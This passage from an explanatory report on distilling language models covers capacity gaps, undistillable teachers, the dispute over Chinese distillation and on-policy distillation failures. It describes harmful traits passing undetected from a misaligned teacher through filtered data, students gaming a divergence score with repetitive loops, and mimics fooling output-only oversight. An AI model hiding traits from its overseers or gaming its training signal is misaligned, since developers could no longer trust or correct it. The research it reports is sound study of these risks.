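| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Long traces hurt the three smallest students and helped the others. Teacher size mattered less for small students, and only the smallest did clearly worse with the larger teacher. Small models that specialised in math had less trouble with long traces, so Li and colleagues suspected that a lack of relevant knowledge was part of the problem.

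Brief training may also be part of the reason. After learning from long traces, the student with 3 billion parameters solved 56.2% of a set of math problems. DeepSeek's student had half as many parameters but solved 83.9% of a selection from the same collection. It started from a model specialised in math and trained on about 100 times as many examples. Small students can therefore benefit from long traces under the right conditions.

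In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated Li and colleagues' experiment and added a missing comparison with each student's score before distillation. Most students had scored higher before distillation, so the original experiment had mostly compared teachers by how much they lowered their students' scores. Kajitsuka and colleagues suggest that the students could already solve many such problems and that the extra training overwrote some of that ability.

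Li and colleagues also used only problems that both teachers solved. This keeps the comparison between the teachers' explanations fair, but it removes one of the stronger teacher's main advantages, its ability to provide solutions to harder problems.

In a more practical test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 sets of reasoning puzzles on which the teachers far outperformed the students, and used every problem that each teacher solved. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation reliably helped on 11 sets. On eight of those, the smallest students learned more from the smaller teacher, which fits the capacity gap. When the researchers compared short traces with long ones, distillation reliably helped on ten sets, but only two fitted the capacity gap.

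They conclude that the capacity gap exists but often matters less than having a good teacher. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students generally did at least as well. Still, eight out of 11 is a large share. Most of the sets left only about 100 puzzles for testing, so small differences could be due to chance. They advise checking that distillation improves the student at all and, if it does, preferring a teacher that is clearly better.

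#### A formula for the capacity gap

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the capacity gap in models learning to predict ordinary web text. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and the students learned from the teachers' full probabilities. The researchers measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts new text better. In simplified notation, they found that the student's loss follows

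$$L_S = L_T + m(L_T, \tilde{L}_S)\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $L_T$ is the teacher's loss, and everything after the plus sign is the extra loss from imperfect imitation. The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets more parameters, $N_S$, or more training tokens, $D_S$. The factor $m$ grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. $m$ also depends on $\tilde{L}_S$, the loss the student would have reached by learning from the same amount of text without a teacher. The remaining letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

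Improving the teacher therefore lowers the teacher's own loss but raises the extra loss from imitation. For example, suppose the teacher's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.4 and then to 2.2, while the extra loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.5. The student's loss is the sum of the two, so it falls from 2.7 to 2.6 and then returns to 2.7. The second improvement in the teacher makes the student worse.

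A teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a long time was as useful as a large one trained briefly if both predicted text equally well. The capacity gap is therefore a difference in how well the teacher and student can learn, and size is only one cause of it.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that, given enough data and computing power, a student does at least as well by learning from ordinary text as by learning from a teacher. Distillation is more efficient only when the student's training budget is limited and the teacher already exists or has other uses. For a company that buys answers from someone else's model, the teacher already exists, and the company avoids paying to train it.

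The formula describes text prediction by students trained on all the teacher's probabilities. It may be inaccurate for a student that learns to reason from text alone.

### Distillation traps and undistillable teachers

Zhan and colleagues found that common words such as "the" account for much of the measured difference between teachers and students. They call this effect tail noise and identify it as one of several traps that can make distillation fail.

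Another trap, off-policy instability, affects methods that try to improve the student's own likely answers using only answers written by the teacher. To correct for the mismatch, these methods multiply the contribution of each answer $s$ by

$$\frac{\pi_S(s)}{\pi_T(s)}$$

which is the probability of the whole answer under the student divided by its probability under the teacher. If the student gives every token 90% of the probability that the teacher does, this ratio for a 500-token answer is $0.9^{500}$, or about $10^{-23}$. Nearly all the answers then count for almost nothing, and a few unusual ones can dominate the result. Zhan and colleagues' estimates of the difference between teacher and student ranged from slightly below zero, which is impossible for this quantity, to almost 100 billion. Ordinary training on a teacher's text doesn't use this ratio, so it avoids the problem.

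Zhan and colleagues consider the gap between teacher and student the most fundamental trap. A teacher may give poor guidance about reasoning unlike its own. To test this, they compared the teacher's probabilities for right and wrong answers that a student had written to the same question. On one set of math problems, the probabilities favoured the wrong answer for 22% to 36% of questions, depending on the models. On a set of graduate-level questions, the figure for Qwen models was 60% to 66%, and the largest teacher did worst.

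Zhan and colleagues then widened this gap deliberately. They gave teachers further training that rewarded correct answers and penalised large departures from their original behaviour. It also rewarded text that a smaller model would have been unlikely to write. Turning that last reward into a penalty produced teachers that were easier to learn from. The table shows accuracy on the same math problems:

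| Model | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 63.9% | 62.5% |
| Undistillable teacher | 64.9% | 65.1% |
| Student before distillation | 41.3% | 52.6% |
| Student of the original teacher | 49.5% | 50.2% |
| Student of the easier teacher | 52.3% | 61.5% |
| Student of the undistillable teacher | 16.5% | 21.5% |

The undistillable teachers solved as many problems as before, but their students did far worse than they would have without a teacher. Some of these students reached the right answer, began to check it and then changed it to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same text, it kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time.

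This protection can make the teacher less accurate. When Zhan and colleagues used only math problems to train the Qwen teacher to be undistillable, its accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 65.5% to 48.2%. The students in these experiments also learned from the teachers' probabilities, which most customers of a closed model can't see, so the results are only indirect evidence that the method would stop someone who copies text.

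### What a closed model's text leaves out

Student models are usually trained on a stronger model's reasoning text alone, and Kajitsuka and colleagues give two reasons for this. A company that sells access to a model usually keeps the model's training data, design and most of its token probabilities private. Even the full probabilities might be hard to use, because models from different families often divide text into different tokens.

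Many companies also withhold their models' raw reasoning. OpenAI, for example, has shown users only summaries since it released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. A summary may mention the main steps but omit the calculations and failed attempts. Someone who trains a model on these summaries is much like an investor who sees a fund's holdings at the end of the quarter but not the trades in between.

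Even without the traces, a developer can use the teacher's final answers as an answer key to filter their own model's solutions. They can also ask the teacher to grade those solutions, a use that Gudibande and colleagues mention but did not test. Hiding the traces therefore makes imitation harder, but a rival can still learn from the model in other ways.

### The dispute over Chinese models

OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

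According to the agencies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies used intermediaries to get around access restrictions and extracted reasoning traces, among other methods. They describe distillation as the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and say DeepSeek used it to train R1.

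The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied earlier accusations, TechRadar reported. Chinese officials also responded to US complaints at a meeting in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

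The same investigation found disagreement about how much distillation matters. A US official said Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike and a critic of the practice, who also called it only "part of the reason" for China's progress.

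#### Evidence that copying occurred

Some Chinese researchers have openly described training on American models' outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found the practice in mainstream industrial use. In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Distillation is also common outside China and is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

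A model's answers can also contain traces of copying. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) checked whether models contradicted themselves about their identity and measured how closely different models' answers resembled one another. They found strong signs of distillation in most of the well-known models they tested; the exceptions were Claude, Gemini and the Chinese model Doubao. But a model can also pick up another model's phrases from public web pages, and the 2023 study found that a student can closely resemble its teacher in style without matching its ability.

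#### Evidence of how much ability it transferred

The number of tokens extracted from a model doesn't show how much distillation contributed. A few billion tokens are a tiny share of the trillions used to train a large model. But DeepSeek's 800,000 examples probably contained a few billion tokens at most, and they were enough to bring a much smaller model close to R1's performance. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the accusers' disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector.

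DeepSeek's own experiments are some evidence that copied reasoning was not essential. Before R1, DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, using fixed rules to check its answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, nearly R1's final score. However, the starting model might already have learned from text written by American models.

To rule out copied reasoning traces, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a small math model released in August 2024, a month before o1. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally trained version. It therefore learned to reason better without traces from o1, but it still scored far below R1. DeepSeek is also a party to the dispute, so an independent test would be more convincing.

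There are also reasons to expect distillation to have a substantial effect. US restrictions on chip exports limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, and Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is most useful when a student's training budget is small. Distillation could also save a company months of work without changing how good its model eventually becomes, and comparing finished models would then miss much of the benefit.

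To measure directly how much the American models' text helped, someone would have to train the same starting model twice with the same budget, once with that text and once without it, and compare the scores. None of the accusations or replies includes such a comparison, so the evidence that companies copied American models is much stronger than any estimate of how much they gained.

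## Training on AI demonstrations so that less is lost

A developer who can run the teacher can use it to assess what the student writes, as well as to collect answers. This helps with errors that take the student into unfamiliar situations. Other losses need different remedies, such as scoring the student on its results or recording more of the information the teacher had.

### On-policy distillation

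On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to language models. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token. Training then makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

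If the student makes a mistake in the third line of a solution, the teacher's scores for the fourth line take that mistake into account.

Training usually minimises the reverse KL divergence, which at each position in the student's text is

$$\sum_v p_S(v)\,\ln\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

As before, $p_S(v)$ and $p_T(v)$ are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token $v$. The forward KL divergence swaps $p_S$ and $p_T$, and minimising it is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy in ordinary distillation from full probabilities. Both divergences are zero when the probabilities match.

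Suppose a math solution can continue with method A or method B, and the teacher chooses A 90% of the time:

| Student's probability of A | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.11 | infinite |

If the student chooses each method half the time and writes B, its score is $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. If it writes A, the score is $\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59$. Training therefore moves it towards A. The last row shows how the two measures differ. Under reverse KL, a student that never uses B receives only a small penalty, so a small model can concentrate on what the teacher does most often. Its answers may then vary less than the teacher's.

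*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form of training, and Gu and colleagues developed a related method, MiniLLM, in the same year. Agarwal and colleagues used a teacher with about 3 billion parameters and students with 77 million to 800 million. Their method improved the students more than older forms of distillation did, on average by about 2.1 times as much in summarising articles, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. The best measure of divergence depended on the task. The students had first been trained in the ordinary way, because a teacher can give useful feedback only on reasonably good text.

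Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) reports large savings in computing. A student with 8 billion parameters first learned from answers to 400,000 prompts and scored 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The company estimated that ordinary distillation would need answers to about 2 million prompts to do as well. That would take 9 times as much computing if the answers already existed, and 30 times as much if the teacher had to generate them. These figures depend on extending a trend line far beyond the data. The teacher in the second stage also had 8 billion parameters, so the experiment didn't test whether a small model can learn a much larger one's abilities.

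The same method can restore skills that other training has damaged. After Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on a mixture of company documents and chats, the model's score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation, with the model's earlier version as the teacher, raised the score to 83%, and the model retained what it had learned from the documents.

### When the teacher's scores mislead the student

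Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the puzzle as arithmetic. The teacher gave low scores to the words that led to this mistake, but not to the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the words before it.

If the teacher doesn't give low scores where the student goes wrong, it may approve of the rest of the answer. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that even a capable teacher can mislead after a student's error. In a test reported in ULab UIUC's *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, a teacher with 14 billion parameters answered 62.1% of graduate-level science questions correctly by itself, but only 46.0% when it had to continue an answer that a student had begun.

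The study behind that test, by Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), found that the results of on-policy distillation for math depended heavily on the choice of teacher. In some runs, students improved at first and then collapsed, and by step 1,000 one student was writing "maybe" almost continuously.

Part of the cause was that the researchers computed reverse KL over only the 20 most likely tokens to save memory. The gradient contains an extra term that cancels over the whole vocabulary but not over 20 tokens, so training raised a token's probability only if the teacher's probability was more than about 2.7 times the student's. If the teacher's probability was higher by less than that, training could lower the token's probability instead. A corrected formula kept training stable.

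#### Training only on problems the student fails

A teacher's help can lower a student's accuracy even when it targets problems the student struggles with, where help seems most useful. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried eight versions of on-policy distillation with 904 math problems that the student got wrong at least a quarter of the time. Accuracy fell in all eight, even though the student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's during training.

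The size of the decline is uncertain because the main test had only 30 problems, and accuracy changed by 0, −7 and −20 percentage points across three runs of the same version. The same training pipeline did raise accuracy with a weaker student and easier problems, from 43.6% to 48.2% on a test of 1,319 problems.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's advice on how to continue a faulty solution can reinforce the fault. This explanation fits the teacher's drop from 62.1% to 46.0% when it continued a student's text. But their successful test used different models as well as different problems, so it doesn't prove the explanation.

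#### Agreement on meaningless text

A student can even come to match its teacher's predictions by writing repetitive nonsense. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that on-policy distillation increased the share of a student's answers with repetitive loops from 16.8% to 48.4%. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases when given text that had already begun to loop.

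Repetition makes the next token easy to predict for both the student and the teacher. Suppose the reverse KL is 0.05 per token in a normal solution, while starting a loop adds 5 once and each later token adds 0.0004. Over 1,000 tokens, the normal solution has a total divergence of 50 and the loop about 5.4. The looping student therefore appears to match its teacher much better, even though it hasn't solved the problem.

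Thinking Machines Lab called reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value means that the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But a student stuck in a loop can still get a low value, because the teacher computes each word's probability from the preceding words, which the student wrote. Once those words repeat, the teacher can assign high probability to more repetition.

Yu and colleagues trained the student model only where it disagreed most with the teacher. They limited the influence of tokens to which the teacher gave almost no probability, and trained the student directly on tokens that the teacher gave high probability but the student rarely wrote. Accuracy on math problems was about 20%, compared with 6.9% for the standard method, and answers were much shorter.

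Another possible remedy is an objective that scores the whole answer, so that each token is also judged by how it affects what comes later. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls the usual token-by-token objective "myopic" because it treats each next-token choice separately. But Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* that giving more weight to later effects makes training noisier and less stable. A whole-answer objective wouldn't necessarily stop loops either, since the loop in the example has a low total divergence.

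#### Choosing the teacher and the text

As with distillation from text, a higher-scoring model is not always a better teacher. ULab UIUC reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning taught better than an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that success requires the two models to reason in compatible ways and the teacher to have abilities that the student hasn't already encountered in training. A developer can also test a teacher beforehand by checking whether it scores the student's correct answers higher than the student's wrong ones. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that this test predicted the course of training better than the teacher's ability did.

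Whether the student or the teacher writes the training text may also matter less than the early results suggested. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) varied the source of the text, the measure of divergence and the learning rate separately. With forward KL, students did well whether they trained on their own text or the teacher's, but with reverse KL they did better when they trained on their own text. Training on their own text also helped students with harder versions of an arithmetic task, though this advantage did not reliably persist after later reinforcement learning. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that a single batch of the student's text, collected before training, often works better than new text collected throughout training.

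On-policy distillation is nevertheless in wide use. Yu and colleagues list Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the open-weight models trained with it.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

A student that imitates perfectly also copies the teacher's poor choices. In the earlier example, the teacher chose method A 90% of the time. Suppose A leads to the right answer 60% of the time and B 80%. The teacher and a perfect imitator both get $0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 62\%$ of the answers right. On-policy distillation penalises the student for using B more often than the teacher does. A reward for right answers can teach the student to use B every time and reach 80%.

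Imitation is still a useful first stage, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from. A student that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 99% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row. If imitation raises its success rate to one in 20, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

In 2025, the Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, starting from similar students that had already learned from a teacher's text. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the results:

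| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning raised the AIME score by 12.6 points, which supports DeepSeek's expectation that it would improve distilled models. On-policy distillation raised the score by 19.4 points with a tenth of the computing time, but it needed a strong, already trained teacher. The table doesn't include the teacher's scores, so we can't tell from it whether either student surpassed the teacher.

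Reinforcement learning is slower than learning from a teacher that scores every token, partly because it gives the student only one score for a whole attempt. Thinking Machines Lab improved a model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used it to teach the original version, which caught up in fewer than 10 steps.

Student models are sometimes right where their teachers are wrong. *DuoOPD* (2026) compared a Llama student with its teacher before distillation and found this in 5.9% of biology responses and 9.8% of physics responses. Ordinary on-policy distillation ignores correctness, so it can train the student to stop giving these correct answers.

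Several methods therefore combine the teacher's scores with the student's results. Agarwal and colleagues added a reward for good results to the penalty for departing from the teacher. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) gives more weight to a teacher's choice if it improves the expected result when the student finishes the task from there. Suppose the teacher succeeds 95% of the time with method A, but the student succeeds only 60% of the time with A and 80% with B. The student should use B, even though the teacher should keep using A. In math and coding tests, the paper's method did better than either on-policy distillation or a standard form of reinforcement learning.

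### How a copier can beat its demonstrators

A student trained without any reward can also outperform the people or models it imitates if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of many chess players finds the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of six weaker moves at random. Each weaker move then appears in 10% of the records, so a model that always plays the most common move will always play the best one. But if 60% of the players make the same mistake, the model will always make it too.

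Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this with chess models, each trained only to predict the next move in games by human players below a certain rating. The researchers then set the temperature close to zero, so that the models nearly always played the move with the highest predicted probability.

| Highest player rating in the training data | Model's approximate rating |
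|---|---|
| 1000 | 1500 |
| 1300 | 1500 |
| 1500 | No higher than its players |

For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, the lower temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions where the choice of move mattered a lot.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model didn't play better than the players it was trained on because their moves were less varied, and they did measure less variety in the games of the higher-rated groups. But all three models ended up rated near 1500, so they may also have been limited by having only 50 million parameters and no board position as input.

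*DOPD* (2026) describes the teacher's performance as a theoretical ceiling for ordinary on-policy distillation. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar limit for a student that reproduces the average of several experts' probabilities and samples from that average. Such a student can't outperform the best expert, but one that always picks the most likely option can, though only when that option is the best. In the example with two methods, a student that always chose A would get 60% right, slightly less than its teacher.

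### What a demonstration should record

A useful record of a coding agent's work would include more than the finished program. For each step, the record could also contain the files and messages the agent had read, the fixes it considered, the probability it gave each fix, and the output of any command it ran.

The information the teacher had during a demonstration seems to matter most when it differs from task to task. ULab UIUC reports that distillation failed on math when the teacher had each problem's answer and the student didn't. The student learned a compromise among teachers that knew different answers, much like the clone in the two-door game. Distillation worked well when the teacher's extra information was the same set of instructions for every task. The failure on math isn't universal, since the 2026 study of overconfidence found that a similar method greatly improved accuracy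 on science questions. A record of what the teacher knew would at least let a developer find the demonstrations that might cause this failure.

Yang and colleagues measured how much missing information can lower a student's accuracy. On 116 problems that the student didn't always solve, showing it a worked solution raised its accuracy by 26.9 points, though some of that gain may have come from copying the answer. On the 57 problems it had never solved, it got only 17.5% right even when shown the solution, so a lack of information was not its only difficulty.

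The evidence for recording alternatives is stronger. Evaluations gave the chess networks their lead over the clone. Yu and colleagues also taught their student only the teacher's preferred tokens that it rarely wrote, which raised the student's accuracy from 6.9% to 18.3%.

The speech experiments with soft targets support recording the teacher's confidence too, provided the student learns its own success rate instead of copying the teacher's.

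A record of failures and recoveries should also mark which steps were mistakes and who made them, so that a developer can avoid training on the faulty turns, as the work on coding agents recommends.

The case for including tool results in demonstrations rests mainly on logic. Song and Zheng note that an agent's situation includes what its tools return and what it remembers, not just the text it has written. If a test fails and the agent changes a line in response, the change looks arbitrary in a record that omits the test's output. No experiment seems to have isolated how much performance a student loses when its demonstrations leave out tool results.

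### Inheriting traits from unrelated data

Better copying can also pass on unwanted traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit a strict number format, then trained another copy of the original model on the remaining sequences. After training, this copy named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before.

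More worryingly, harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They had it write reasoning traces for math problems and kept only those that were correct and appeared harmless. Students trained on these traces sometimes gave harmful answers too, while students of ordinary teachers did not. Neither language models nor the researchers could reliably find signs of the traits in the data.

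The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. As a simplified example of why a shared starting point matters, suppose one parameter affects both a model's choice of animals and its choice of numbers. Training the teacher to love owls raises this parameter from 1 to 1.1, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts at 1 can match those numbers by raising the same parameter, so it also comes to favour owls. In a student from a different base model, other parameters may control the numbers, so it can learn to match the teacher's numbers without changing its preference for animals.

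Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $\delta$ be the small difference between the teacher's parameters and the shared starting point, and let $J$ describe how the outputs change with the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If training reduces the squared difference, one small step changes the student's parameters by $\Delta = \eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and

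$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student's parameters away from the teacher's, whatever the training data is about. This doesn't guarantee that every trait will pass to the student after longer training.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was fragile in models whose parameters are public. It depended on LoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed for training by adjusting only a small set of parameters added to a fixed model. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of these parameters and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. In one test, a student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the instructions matched those in training, but only to 12.9%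 without them.

These results make accidental transfer look less likely, at least for simple preferences in small models. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's models, where the original effect was most reliable, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning works. Cloud and colleagues' expanded version in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), includes a small image classifier that picked up information from a teacher with a different starting point, according to DAIR.AI's summary, *Subliminal Learning*. Using a different base model therefore reduces the risk but may not remove it.

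On-policy distillation tends to work best when the teacher and student reason in similar ways, as two versions of the same base model often do. But a teacher that shares the student's base model is also the most likely to pass on a trait that no filter can find in the data, so developers face a difficult choice of teacher.

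## Judging an agent by its outputs alone

People who choose a fund manager or supervise an AI agent often have to rely on output-only oversight, which means judging an agent by its actions or results without seeing how it arrived at them. This can work well for deciding whether one output is good, but badly for deciding whether the agent will keep producing good ones. If a stranger tells you the combination of a safe, you can check it by trying to open the safe. But even if it opens, you have learned little about whether to take the stranger's advice on investing the money inside.

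### How long a track record has to be

The usual test of a fund's record compares its average return above Treasury bills with the uncertainty in that average. Suppose the yearly excess returns average $m$ and have volatility $\sigma$, and one year's result doesn't affect the next. After $N$ years, the standard error of the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. The t-statistic is the average divided by its standard error:

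$$t = \frac{m}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}} = S\sqrt{N}$$

Here $S = m/\sigma$ is the Sharpe ratio. Researchers usually ask for a t-statistic of about 2, which a fund with no true excess return would reach by luck about 2% of the time. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, reaching a t-statistic of 2 takes $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$ years.

Even then, a manager whose true Sharpe ratio is 0.5 has only an even chance of passing, because good or bad luck moves the result above or below 2. An 80% chance of passing takes about twice as long:

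| True Sharpe ratio | Years for an even chance of passing | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Using monthly returns instead of annual ones doesn't shorten the wait. There are 12 times as many of them, but the monthly Sharpe ratio is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{12}$, and the two effects cancel.

A fund can also pass without a skilled manager. At the US stock market's Sharpe ratio of 0.49, an index fund would typically pass after about 17 years. To test a manager's skill, an investor must use the abnormal return and its volatility in the formula instead.

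The formula also assumes that past ups and downs show how bad a future year could be, which is far from true for some strategies.

### How an unskilled manager can match a skilled one

In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) proved that a manager with no skill can reproduce a skilled manager's returns for years without knowing how the skilled manager earns them. Suppose the skilled manager beats Treasury bills by 10% every year. The mimic starts with \$100 and sells 110 options, each paying its buyer \$1 if the stock market falls below a certain level. At 9.09 cents each, the options bring in \$10, so the fund has \$110, just enough to pay every buyer.

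If the market stays above that level, the fund keeps the \$110 and has gained 10%. If the market falls below it, the fund loses everything. At a fair price, the chance that the fund must pay out is one in 11, so its expected value is $\tfrac{10}{11} \times 110 = 100$ dollars. The mimic adds nothing on average but usually reports a 10% gain.

A mimic who repeats the bet every year survives $n$ years with probability $1/1.1^n$:

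| Years | Chance that the fund survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 30 | 6% |

Foster and Young's theorem covers any series of gains. If the mimic wants to multiply the fund by $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$ relative to a benchmark, with every $x_t$ at least 1, the chance of success is at least $1/(x_1x_2\cdots x_T)$. The chance can be higher because share prices tend to rise, which makes the option somewhat less likely to pay out than its price implies.

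Until the crash, both managers' records show a steady 10% return with no volatility, which would count as overwhelming evidence of skill under the t-test. If one manager in ten is skilled and the rest are mimics, only about 22% of those with a perfect ten-year record are skilled.

The mimic can be honest, since a manager who believes the market won't fall can make the same bets and produce the same record.

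#### Why changing the manager's pay doesn't help

Hedge fund managers often charge 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the gains. Foster and Young calculated the fees under this scheme over ten years for a fund that starts with \$100 million. A skilled manager who earns 10% above a safe return of 5% collects more than \$80 million, and a mimic of that manager can expect more than \$40 million.

Paying the bonus only at the end doesn't solve the problem, because the mimic still has a 39% chance of reaching the tenth year and would then collect a bonus on a much larger fund. Requiring managers to invest their own money in the fund doesn't remove the incentive either.

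A penalty for losses seems more promising, but it drives away skilled managers too. Let $\delta$ be the amount a manager has to deposit against the penalty, $\phi$ the total fee for a successful record, and $X$ the factor by which that record beats the safe return. A skilled manager could invest the deposit privately and gain $\delta(X-1)$, so the job is worth taking only if

$$\phi > \delta(X-1)$$

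The mimic earns the fee with probability $1/X$ and otherwise loses the deposit, so the job is worth taking if

$$\frac{\phi}{X} > \delta\left(1-\frac{1}{X}\right)$$

Multiplying both sides by $X$ gives the skilled manager's condition. Any penalty large enough to deter a mimic who cares only about average earnings therefore also deters the skilled manager.

The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no payment scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on past returns alone. It says pay reforms also require managers to disclose their positions and strategies.

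### Positions that look safe until a crash

Seeing a fund's positions may not be enough to reveal its risks. Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, invented a fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculated what its strategy would have earned at actual market prices from 1992 to 1999:

| | Invented fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
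| Months with a loss, out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

Over eight years, a Sharpe ratio of 1.94 gives a t-statistic of about 5.5. Yet the strategy takes no skill. Each month, the fund sold options that expired within three months and paid their buyers if the S&P 500 fell by more than about 7%. The index had fallen by about 20% in a single day in October 1987, but nothing like that happened during the simulated period.

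An investor who saw a list of these options would recognise the danger, so Lo described a second fund that owned only ordinary shares, in 500 companies. It held 7,057 shares of one company when the price was \$40, 33,013 when the price fell to \$36.50, and 2,441 when it rose to \$41.25. These trades look like those of a cautious manager who buys when shares are cheap and sells when they are expensive.

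The trades follow a formula that reproduces the gains and losses from selling options on 10 million shares. If the price fell far below \$25, the fund would eventually hold nearly all 10 million, bought largely with borrowed money as the price dropped. A short sale missing from a 13F filing is a hidden position. This fund could mislead its investors even if it disclosed every position, because they would also need to know what it would buy next if the price kept falling.

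The risk of a crash is also hard to estimate from past data. If the probability of a disaster in any year is $p$, the standard error of an estimate from $T$ years of data is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/T}$. Lo pointed out that estimating a probability of 5% with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 years of data.

### Whether trading behaviour gives a warning

Copy trading services sometimes monitor how a leader trades to try to spot recklessness before the losses begin. Peng (2026), in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, tested this idea on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange where users' trades are public. From a leaderboard of 37,895 accounts, Peng selected the 10,395 that had held at least \$25,000 at some point before June 2025, as leaders someone might want to copy.

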